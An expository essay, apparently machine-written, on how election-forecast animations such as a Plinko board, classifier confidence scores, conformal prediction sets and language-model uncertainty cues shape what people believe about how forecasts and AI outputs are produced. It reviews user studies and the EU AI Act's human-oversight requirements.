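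Kay's package uses the same formula to set the height of a board, but the two versions form the pile of balls differently. Kay's package places the balls at quantiles of the published forecast, whatever its shape, and works backwards from those positions to find the bounces. The 2022 version takes its paths from the possible combinations of fair bounces, and its pile only roughly matches the forecast's mean and spread.

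The formula also limits where designers can use the board, because doubling the spread quadruples the number of rows. In one of their 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues widened the displayed forecasts to counteract people's habit of treating a likely winner as a certain one. This roughly doubled the dotplot's standard deviation. A Plinko board would have needed about four times as many rows, so they left it out of that experiment.

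### What the pegs leave out

In the design history, Yang and colleagues describe a mechanistic analogy as one that fully connects the animation to the process that generated the data. The board fits that description only in a narrow sense. Its bounces would give about the same distribution as the election model, but the model didn't use bounces, and no peg stands for a poll, a voter or a polling company.

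The number of rows on the board depends on the forecast's total uncertainty, including errors in the polls that have nothing to do with how many days are left. But a viewer might reasonably take each row for a day of the campaign, because the model assumes that support for a candidate drifts randomly from day to day, and a ball also drifts in small random steps. Forecasts usually become more certain as election day approaches, so the boards would tend to get shorter, which would seem to confirm this reading.

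The most important omission is how the forecasters know where to drop the balls. The model has to work out the drop point from the polls, but on the board it is fixed from the start. If the polls overstate one candidate's support by much more than the model allows for, the drop point will be wrong, and the whole pile will be in the wrong place. An overseer can't tell this from watching the balls, because even a wide scatter is centered on the drop point, whether or not that point is right.

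### How voters reacted in 2022

Yang and colleagues tested the board on real elections. In October 2022, 1,327 people took a first survey about their emotions and their trust in election forecasts. Before election day, 1,020 people from 15 states returned to see the forecast for their own state's governor's race. The website randomly assigned each person a single dotplot, a pair of dotplots, a pair of shaded intervals or the Plinko board. After the election, 884 came back to see the same display with the result added.

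The differences between displays were small. On seven-point scales, people who saw the shaded intervals rated their trust in the forecast's accuracy, reliability and similar qualities 0.29 points higher than people who saw Plinko. Their emotional trust, measured by faith and personal attachment, was 0.55 points higher. But Plinko viewers reported the most positive emotions, 0.31 points above those who saw the paired dotplots.

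On the website, people also said what they thought the forecasters were trying to do. The table compares responses about Plinko with the range across the other three displays before the election.

| What the forecasters seemed to want | Plinko | Other displays |
|---|---|---|
| To entertain | 6% | 0% |
| To show uncertainty | 9% | 2–4% |
| To give an unbiased, accurate or realistic forecast | 9% | 17–23% |
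| Something immoral, such as swaying voters | 5% | 7–13% |

Few people suspected the Plinko board of being propaganda, and few associated it with accuracy. Before the election, when people explained why they did or didn't trust the forecast, 32 of the 278 responses about Plinko (12%) described it as unscientific, random or irrelevant to elections. After the election, 13 of 224 did (6%). The complaint may have become rarer because people could now write about the result instead. The forecasts had picked the winner in 14 of the 15 states, and the most common reason people gave for trusting a forecast was now that it matched the result.

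### Choosing between balls and dots

The team's three 2024 experiments with invented presidential elections also tested whether people would keep using a forecast after seeing it succeed and fail. Each participant went through ten elections, two of which the forecast got wrong. In each one, they saw a forecast, decided whether to vote, learned the result and rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the forecast was. Then they chose which website to use for the next election, and each website had its own display. Yang and colleagues estimated how likely participants were to choose each display in the last round.

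| People | Choices in the last round |
|---|---|
| 300 | Text 0.44, dotplot 0.37, intervals 0.18 |
| 119 | Dotplot 0.66, Plinko 0.34 |
| 79 | Text 0.56, dotplot 0.44 |

The team suspected that the long animation had counted against Plinko in 2022, so they cut it from 60 seconds to 20 and made it start automatically. The 119 participants initially seemed about equally willing to use either display, but by the last round they still chose the dotplot about twice as often as Plinko. Yet they rated their trust in both at roughly 5 out of 7.

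Yang and colleagues treat the choice of website as a sign of trust, and argue that actions reveal more than ratings do. They may be right, but people also choose things for convenience. The dotplot appears as soon as the page opens, while the board takes 20 seconds to show much the same picture. Across the three experiments, 22% of participants said they had chosen a website because it seemed accurate, but 19% mentioned how easy it was to understand, 11% how easy it was to read and 4% how quickly they could finish. Because the ratings were similar, convenience is a plausible explanation for at least part of the gap.

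One participant chose a website "because i could watch how people voted". This participant seems to have mistaken falling balls for votes, although the paper doesn't identify which display the comment was about.

### What the bouncing adds

The best argument for the board is that it shows chance at work, and interviews with 13 people before the 2022 election roughly tested this. Another prototype also dropped dots into piles, but without pegs. Eleven people thought it illustrated certainty, and one complained that "you already knew where the ball was going to land". Ten of the 13 said Plinko made the race feel uncertain. But Yang and colleagues also report that 11 got a sense of certainty from Plinko, so some must have felt both. The sense of certainty came partly from the balls starting on the favourite's side.

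Voting decisions in the 2024 experiments also suggest that the Plinko board made upsets seem more possible. People whose candidate had little chance were more likely to vote if they saw Plinko instead of the dotplot, while people whose candidate was far ahead may have been slightly less likely to. This evidence is indirect, and Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from votes in an experiment.

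Seven of the 13 interviewees recognised Plinko, while one who had never seen it thought it was a maze. Yang and colleagues found that all the animations confused people somewhat, but concluded that familiar and mechanistic analogies seemed to reduce the confusion. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but this is a reason to prefer Plinko to an unexplained animation.

However, people who recognise the game may not know where balls usually land. Visitors to Kay's website need some idea of this, because it asks how surprised they would be by an outcome if they dropped a ball into a real board of the same size. DiBerardino, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Plinko*, asked 266 Canadian students to draw where they expected balls to land before any had fallen. Some drew a bell shape, but others drew two or three peaks, a flat line or a jagged one. The on-screen board had 29 pegs above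 40 slots, so the students couldn't easily have worked out the answer from the layout. Still, designers can't assume that everyone starts with a bell curve in mind.

After the students watched 50 balls fall, the similarity between their drawings and where the balls had landed rose from 0.42 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who watches all 100 balls on an election board is therefore likely to learn more than someone who drops only one.

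A vivid display can also hold people's attention without improving their understanding. *NephoCodex* (Weng and Wen, 2026) presented weather forecasts through real mist, air currents and light. The installation gave people a stronger sense of presence than ordinary charts did, but the results were inconclusive on whether they found the data easier to understand. An exhibition designer consulted for the paper pointed out that viewers would need to distinguish changes caused by the weather data from changes caused by "the air conditioning in the room". Plinko has a similar problem because people watch the individual bounces, which carry no information about the forecast, unlike the drop point, the height of the board and the final pile.

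### Whether anyone thought the balls made the forecast

A person who called the board "random" may have believed that the forecasters got their numbers by dropping balls, and distrusted the forecast for that reason. Another may have known that the numbers came from polls but found a game show a silly way to present them. Only the first misunderstood how the forecast was made, but the researchers counted both kinds of comment in the same category. The trust ratings and the choices of website are just as ambiguous.

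The captions probably helped some people. According to one, the paths "roughly match the uncertainty in our forecast", which implies that the forecast existed before the balls fell. But a viewer could miss this, and four of the 13 interviewees had already thought that animations showed a model running. The 2022 survey asked people about their first impressions, their reasons for trust, the forecasters' intentions and anything confusing. It didn't ask how they thought the forecasters had produced the numbers.

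A transfer question, which asks what the model would do in a changed situation, could have revealed what people believed. One such question is, "Suppose the website drops all 100 balls again, but there are no new polls. Could the forecasters' estimate of Kemp's chance of winning change?" The correct answer is no, but someone who thinks the balls produce the forecast should say yes. The question has to mention the forecasters' estimate because otherwise someone who knows how real boards behave might say yes, meaning only that the pile of balls could change.

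A second question could be what would happen to the board if the forecasters removed polls that a company had invented. The drop point and the height could both change. A viewer who expects only a few balls to disappear probably thinks that each ball is a poll. If a viewer expects no change, they may think that the pegs alone determine where the balls land. Researchers would need to put the same questions to people who had seen the plain dotplot, since some of them might also think that the forecasters had dropped balls or drawn lots.

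## Confidence scores and prediction sets in AI-assisted decisions

Some models display their uncertainty to a person who has to decide a particular case, such as a radiologist reading a scan or a loan officer reviewing an application. Many of these models are classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier usually expresses its uncertainty as a confidence score, which is a percentage attached to a label, or as a prediction set, which is a list of labels that should contain the right one in a stated percentage of cases.

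### From raw scores to a percentage

Suppose a camera photographs animals near a sheep farm at night, and a ranger has to decide whether to warn the farmer about wolves. A neural network sorts each photo into one of four labels. Its last layer produces a raw score for each label, say 3 for dog, 2 for wolf, 1 for fox and 0 for deer. The softmax formula turns these into percentages:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

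Here z_i is the raw score for label i, and the sum runs over all four labels. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 31.2. Dividing each by that total gives 64% for dog, 24% for wolf, 9% for fox and 3% for deer, so the ranger's screen shows "dog, 64%".

The percentages depend only on the gaps between the raw scores, so the screen would still show 64% if all four scores were 10 points lower. The percentages also have to add up to 100%, so the model divides that total among dog, wolf, fox and deer even when the photo shows a badger.

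Neural networks can be overconfident, as Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). One way to correct this is to divide the raw scores by a number before applying the formula. Dividing by 2 would lower dog to 46% and raise wolf to 28%. Developers choose the number by comparing the percentages with the right answers for photos the network has not seen.

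Other classifiers get their scores differently. According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), logistic regression produces class probabilities directly, while a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) can use the share of trees that vote for a label as its score. If 64 of 100 trees voted for dog, the ranger would see the same "dog, 64%". Like the factory engineer with 70 coloured figures, the ranger can't tell from the number which method produced it.

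### How a cutoff makes a list

The usual way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. The developers start with correctly labeled photos that the network did not train on. For each photo, they calculate a conformal score, which in the simplest version is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right label. A high score means the network did badly on that photo.

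Suppose there are nine such photos, and the conformal scores are 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.23, 0.34, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.94. The cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

n is the number of photos, α is the error rate the developers will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the sets must contain the right label at least 80% of the time, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is 0.80. For a new photo, the system lists every label whose conformal score is at most 0.80, meaning every label with a probability of at least 20%.

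| New photo | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Deer | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 3% | 1% | 1% | Dog |
| The photo above | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | Dog, wolf |
| Very dark | 35% | 30% | 25% | 10% | Dog, wolf, fox |

The 80% comes from ranking the conformal scores. If the new photo is the same kind of photo as the other nine, the score of its right label is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the right label makes the list. This works even if the network's percentages are badly wrong, because a poor network gets a looser cutoff and longer lists.

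The stated rate depends on the new photos resembling those used to set the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues used 25,000 ordinary images to set a cutoff for sets meant to contain the right label 95% of the time. On other ordinary images, the sets contained it 96% of the time. When the researchers distorted the images as if by frosted glass, the sets got much larger, but the rate still fell to 72%. So a ranger whose camera lens has fogged up should not rely on the stated rate.

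The stated rate is also an average over all photos. Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for particular groups, such as photos that get long lists.

Both teams used a more elaborate method in their experiments. It adds up the probabilities from the most likely label downwards and applies a penalty that keeps the lists short. Cresswell and colleagues' formula also includes a random number, so a label close to the cutoff could be included on one run and left out on the next. A user who sees only the finished list is unlikely to guess this.

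### What these formats may suggest

Softmax calculates the percentages for all the labels at once, and the system's answer is the label with the highest percentage. But a confidence score could look like the result of a second step, in which the system checked how good its answer was. A ranger who believes this may see less need to look at the photo.

In the example, the fox is missing from the prediction set only because its 9% is below the cutoff. But users could see a prediction set as a shortlist that the system deliberated over, and think it had considered the fox and ruled it out. A longer set means that the system is less certain, though it might seem more thorough.

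If the designer used an icon array with 64 dogs among 100 animals, the ranger might think the system had counted similar past photos, just as the engineer pictured 70 burnt-out motors.

These three ideas are hypotheses. A single search found no studies in which researchers asked users of a classifier how it arrived at its uncertainty, but it could easily have missed one. The closest evidence comes from interviews about chatbots in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some participants took a chatbot's confidence to be the probability that its answer was correct. Others took it to be agreement among sources, and some thought it was evidence that the AI had already verified its answer.

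The last interpretation is close to the first hypothesis, so some people do imagine that a model checks its own answers. This belief may be less common with classifiers, which show a label and a percentage. It is easier to imagine a chatbot checking something, because it answers in sentences and may cite web pages. Several interviewees also wanted an explanation of what the scores were based on, so at least some users are aware that they don't know where the scores come from.

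*Understanding Uncertainty* (Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined how lay decision-makers perceive and interpret uncertainty in AI-assisted decisions. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that information about a model's reliability can encourage analytical thinking and reduce over-reliance. People had to slow down to process the uncertainty, and designers have since used such displays to slow users down on purpose.

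### Do people choose better with a list?

The two 2024 experiments on prediction sets tested how accurately people made decisions. Their classifiers are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but how people use prediction sets has probably changed less.

Cresswell and colleagues gave people three tasks: naming an object that flashed on screen for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right label about equally often, but the conformal sets varied in length, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 labels.

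People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels in all three tasks. For the Reddit comments, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with three labels. When the researchers ran the task again with conformal sets averaging 2.8 labels instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 57%. The advantage came largely from cases in which the set had only one label. On the Reddit task, the model's own top answer was right 67% of the time, more often than people with either kind of list. The researchers didn't show people the model's ranking or scores, so people didn't know which label it had ranked first.

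Zhang and colleagues gave 600 people a harder task, labeling 16 images each from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of each person's images had distortions such as snow or blur. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top label with its confidence score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set without scores. The table shows how often people chose the right label. The last two columns cover distorted images that were hard for the model, first those with shorter prediction sets (30 labels on average) and then those with longer ones (91 on average).

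| Display | All images | Hard, shorter sets | Hard, longer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 41% | 24% | 52% |
| Top label | 63% | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten labels | 64% | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 66% | 45% | 51% |

Overall, the three kinds of help were about equally good. Prediction sets were best on hard distorted images when the sets were shorter, and no better than no help when they were longer. On easy distorted images, people did worse with prediction sets (80%) than with a single label (90%).

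For the hard images in the third column, the model's top label was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help, so they evidently followed it some of the time. They may have done so partly because they thought the score meant that the system had checked its answer, but people who can't tell what a picture shows may also take any suggestion they get.

Zhang and colleagues' results look less favourable to prediction sets than Cresswell and colleagues' did, but a set of two labels is a very different aid from a set of 91. Even with ordinary images, when people in Zhang and colleagues' prediction-set group chose wrongly, the right label was in the set 60% of the time. The displays also differed in more than the kind of list, because only the top-label and top-ten displays included confidence scores. Cresswell and colleagues' experiment is the better test of whether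 varying a list's length helps, while Zhang and colleagues' tells us more about the problems long lists can cause.

### Using a list without understanding it

Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the prediction sets contained the right answer. For the Reddit comments, the screen showed "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels. A reader would naturally apply this probability to the comment on the screen, although the method guarantees the rate only on average.

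People chose a label from the conformal set 92% of the time in this task, close to the stated rate, and came similarly close in the other two. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may better communicate when to trust them. I don't think the match is good evidence that people understood the rate. Someone who knew only the set should have chosen from it every time, because choosing a label outside it helps only if you can tell which sets are missing the answer. People may have judged the comments for themselves and usually found that their answer was in the set.

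*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a conformal set is not well defined. The ranger who sees "dog, wolf" knows that both labels passed the cutoff, but not that the network gave one 64% and the other 24%. If a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 30%, the ranger can't tell from the list whether to give one.

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies for using the predictions. Of the 35 people in the top-ten group who said they trusted the predictions, about half put more trust in labels with high scores. Of the 26 in the prediction-set group who said the same, half concentrated on the first few suggestions, which made sense because the researchers had sorted the labels by confidence. The researchers did not ask participants how the classifier had produced the list, and they say it is unclear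 whether users misread the stated rate or wrongly dismiss labels outside the set.

### What later experiments asked

Later experiments have covered more situations but have mostly measured the same kinds of outcome. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), people assessing breast cancer images saw a percentage for each of three categories. The researchers recorded how long each decision took and asked how mentally demanding the task was. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) does report participants' beliefs, but these were about whether the AI performed worse than the participant or the average person.

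In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's prediction of which colour had the most, and judged whether the AI was right. They were told the correct answer after each judgement. In the standard version, the AI's confidence was typically about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. Another version reversed this, so a low score meant the AI was probably right. An ideal observer could judge the AI correctly 97% of the time in either version. As with the bus dotplots, a person could do well without knowing the mechanism, in the reversed version by learning from feedback to trust low scores.

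*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found in two large online experiments that showing good uncertainty information improved people's accuracy, and that different charts worked about equally well. Those charts could still have given people different ideas about the model.

Two studies from late 2026 tested explanations of the AI's uncertainty. In one, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups, and their ratings of how much they relied on the AI didn't differ significantly either. They were somewhat more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they had noticed it. These results don't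 show that the explanations failed to teach people anything, because an explanation could correct a false belief without changing either rating.

The other study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), suggests that some explanations fail. Participants thought aloud while using an AI tool that forecasts and plans shifts. Of their 44 comments about the uncertainty display or its explanation, only five were positive. One person asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?", which suggests they had not yet considered where the uncertainty came from. The confusion persisted even with a note on how to read the display.

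Holstein, Kühl, Vössing and Satzger (2025) study how people rely on AI advice when they know the source of its uncertainty. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcomes themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The ranger's 64% could reflect a photo so dark that nobody could tell a dog from a wolf, or a network trained on very few photos of wolves. More training photos would help only in the second case. Telling users which kind of uncertainty they face explains why the prediction is uncertain, but not how the system calculated the number.

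Two transfer questions would test the hypotheses about scores and lists more directly. Researchers could first ask what would happen to "dog, 64%" if the developers deleted "wolf" from the list of labels and changed nothing else. The score would rise to 84%, because softmax would divide 100% among the three remaining labels. Someone who thinks the system examined the dog and judged how sure it was should expect the score to stay at 64%.

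They could then ask whether the list for this photo could change if the developers had used different photos to set the cutoff. It could, because different photos might have produced a cutoff of 0.70 instead of 0.80. A label would then need a probability of at least 30%, and the wolf would drop off the list. A user who thinks the system deliberated over this one photo has no reason to expect that change.

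### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes the interpretation of such outputs a legal matter. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
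- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The Act's high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, but probably not the ranger's camera. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, however high the system's confidence score is.

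Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU, the rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary of the proposal to delay them, lists Article 14 among the affected duties. Under the final amendment, which took effect in July 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

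Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify whether interpreting an output correctly includes knowing how the system produced it. A provider could argue that a radiologist who knows what a 64% confidence score means has interpreted it correctly. But overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations and notice anomalies, which seems to require some knowledge of the mechanism. For example, a radiologist whose hospital has just bought a new scanner can't tell that a 95% prediction set has become unreliable without knowing that its cutoff was set using the old scanner's images.

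The article requires providers to make correct interpretation possible, but it sets no test of whether overseers achieve it. A provider might therefore add a note to the display and consider the duty met. The nurse-scheduling study is a reason to test the note on users first.

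## Stated confidence, highlighted words and repeated answers from language models

Language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, write free text, unlike classifiers. That text can include statements of uncertainty such as "I'm fairly sure". The screen can also show uncertainty by shading individual words, or by displaying several answers to the same question so that the user can see whether they agree.

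### How each format is produced

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, and the program picks a token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a bridge opened, and it answers, "I'm fairly sure the bridge opened in 1932". The model generated "fairly sure" token by token, just as it generated "1932". No rule ties the phrase to a calculated probability unless the developers have added one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that models tend to express confidence or doubt in phrases that are common in large collections of text, though the models may not have trained on those particular collections.

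Shading uses the token probabilities directly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in each word and displayed

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability).

If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its displayed uncertainty is 29%. The model had a 36% chance of producing all three tokens, so 29% isn't even the chance that it would have written something else, which was 64%.

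More importantly, these probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, not whether the claim is true. In the answer about the bridge, "opened" might get dark shading because "was completed" would have fitted just as well. The year might have almost no shading and still be wrong if the model learned from many web pages that repeat the same mistake.

The program gets repeated answers by running the same question several times. The answers can differ because the program picks tokens at random. If nine out of ten answers are 1932, the model is much more likely to give that year than any other, but the fact-checker still doesn't know how often the model's most frequent answers are right.

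### What people infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

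Participants never saw the numbers the researchers used to measure the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, these came from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true".

The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but the confidence of people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. Some of the models' information about which answers were right therefore didn't reach readers.

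In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. People's estimates rose with the confidence the phrase expressed. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know enough about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted.

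The experiment measured people's confidence, not their beliefs about where the phrases came from. The researchers had asked for the phrase "I am not sure", so anyone who took it as a report of the model's internal state was wrong, though they could not have known this from the text.

Small differences in wording can substantially change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

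### Why people thought the system was unsure

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked people directly why a system expressed doubt. The study had 404 participants answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted its answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…") expression of doubt.

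| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person expressions of doubt made people less likely to accept the AI's answer and more likely to answer correctly. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI did about as well as the best group with it, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

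Afterwards, the 186 people who had seen expressions of doubt explained when and why they thought the system was uncertain. A majority (102) thought it couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found no answer, found conflicting or unreliable ones, or couldn't understand what it found. Ten blamed the question's difficulty. Three thought somebody had programmed the system to express doubt, and one of them imagined "some sort of certainty variable" with a cutoff. A few thought the system wanted to avoid liability or seem more human.

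The researchers had added the doubts themselves, to randomly chosen answers, so none of these explanations was right. Participants had no way to discover this, so their mistakes don't show that they were careless. But their explanations support Hullman's argument that viewers imagine a process behind what they see. The most common explanation, that a search had found too little, could be partly right for a real search chatbot, which retrieves web pages. Even then, the model could write "I'm not sure" when all the pages agree.

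The wording also seems to have affected why people thought the model was unsure. In the first-person group, about 19 of 92 people (20.7%) attributed the doubt to limitations of the AI system itself, compared with about 7 of 94 (7.4%) in the impersonal group. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), but that difference could easily be chance.

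Kim and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, and the answers were otherwise identical, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that the way uncertainty is worded can change what people think caused that uncertainty. However, the analysis of written comments was exploratory and needs a replication.

All three AI groups averaged about 4 out of 5 when asked whether they understood what the answers were based on and when the answers might be wrong. Their sense of understanding evidently didn't depend on knowing how the system worked.

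### Highlights on the wrong words

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlighting with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three pieces of code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, spending up to ten minutes on each. One piece had no highlights, and another had highlights on the tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 0.69.

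The highlights in the remaining piece were based on other programmers' corrections, not on Codex's probabilities. Vasconcelos and colleagues had asked these programmers to correct the same code beforehand, and they highlighted any token that at least four out of six had changed. This was close to the best possible case, because the programmers had already found the errors in that exact code.

One task was to convert a number to base 7. Codex's code was nearly right, but it added an extra "0" to every result. The probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", but not the "0". The highlights based on other people's edits marked only the "0". A new block of code can start in many ways, so each option gets a fairly low probability even when all of them would work.

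| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The programmers finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Highlighting low-probability tokens hardly affected how often programmers changed them (26% with highlights and 23% without), but highlighting the tokens that others had edited raised the rate from 47% to 65%.

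In interviews, a few programmers took uncertainty to mean error. One found it strange that the "AI was highlighting its own mistakes". Several assumed that code without highlights was correct. This belief is more dangerous, because a highlight can't mark a line that is missing from the code. Many also wanted to know how the highlights were computed. They had good reason to ask, since one set came from a model's probabilities and the other from six people's corrections, and the highlights didn't show which was which.

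Villavicencio and colleagues compared shaded words with two other displays in a study of 192 people, who answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. One group saw no display of uncertainty. A second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the researchers got by asking the model for a number. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into arguments for and against a main claim, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with shaded words. The model's underlying answers were the same for all four groups.

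Villavicencio and colleagues found that people who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty display. The other two displays didn't increase agreement. People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less often than the group with no display. They opened a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. All four groups were about equally accurate.

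Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. People may also have thought that the system had checked each argument separately, but the percentages came from the same model that wrote the answer and were later adjusted. Similarly, an answer with little shading may look as if it has passed a check. The study measured agreement, confidence, checking and trust, so it can't show whether people held either belief.

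### Nine answers out of ten

Repeated answers look like the opinions of several witnesses. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand, and ten judges who are each right 70% of the time. If the judges are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. With nine votes for A and one for B, the odds are

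(0.7/0.3)⁹⁻¹ ≈ 880 to 1.

Ten samples from one model can be much weaker evidence than ten independent answers, even if each sample is just as accurate. Suppose a model favours one answer to each question and gives it in 90% of samples. If the favoured answer is right for 75% of questions, any single sample is right 70% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If nine out of ten samples are A, the model almost certainly favours A. But its favoured answer is right for only 75% of questions, so the odds that A is true are about 3 to 1.

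More samples don't help. If 90 out of 100 samples say A, the odds are still 3 to 1, while the same split among 100 independent judges would make A almost certain. The factory's 100 models had the same problem because they all relied on one loose sensor.

Real models' answers tend to vary more on questions they get wrong, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but developers have to measure how strong that evidence is. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines the cases in which agreement doesn't help. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing.

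Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, studied how people interpret repeated answers. They showed 19 people at a university, mostly graduate students, one GPT-4 answer to a question and then ten, or ten and then one. The researchers told participants to imagine having asked the question on ten separate occasions. Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed, but participants explained some of their reasoning in interviews.

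One participant got ten matching answers on whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and thought that the model "might be drawing from a reliable source or database". The participant clearly misread how the model works, since the answers were ten samples from one model. The belief did no harm here because Jupiter is denser, but it would make a repeated error look well sourced. Another participant said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google".

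Disagreement didn't always reduce trust either. One person thought that varied answers about who invented the light bulb showed how much the model knew. In a separate study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a participant trusted ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently.

Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens if a model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, and one of their own examples is such a case. In a logic puzzle about which of three people had an elder brother, eight of GPT-4's ten answers began by naming Keira, even though she was described as the oldest child in her family. Someone who treated the ten answers as independent votes would have been confidently wrong, although several of the answers contradicted themselves later on.

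### Where a stated confidence comes from

Some interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* thought a chatbot's confidence meant that it had completed a check or that its sources agreed, but they could only guess how it arrived at that confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues examined what happens inside three openly available models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026).

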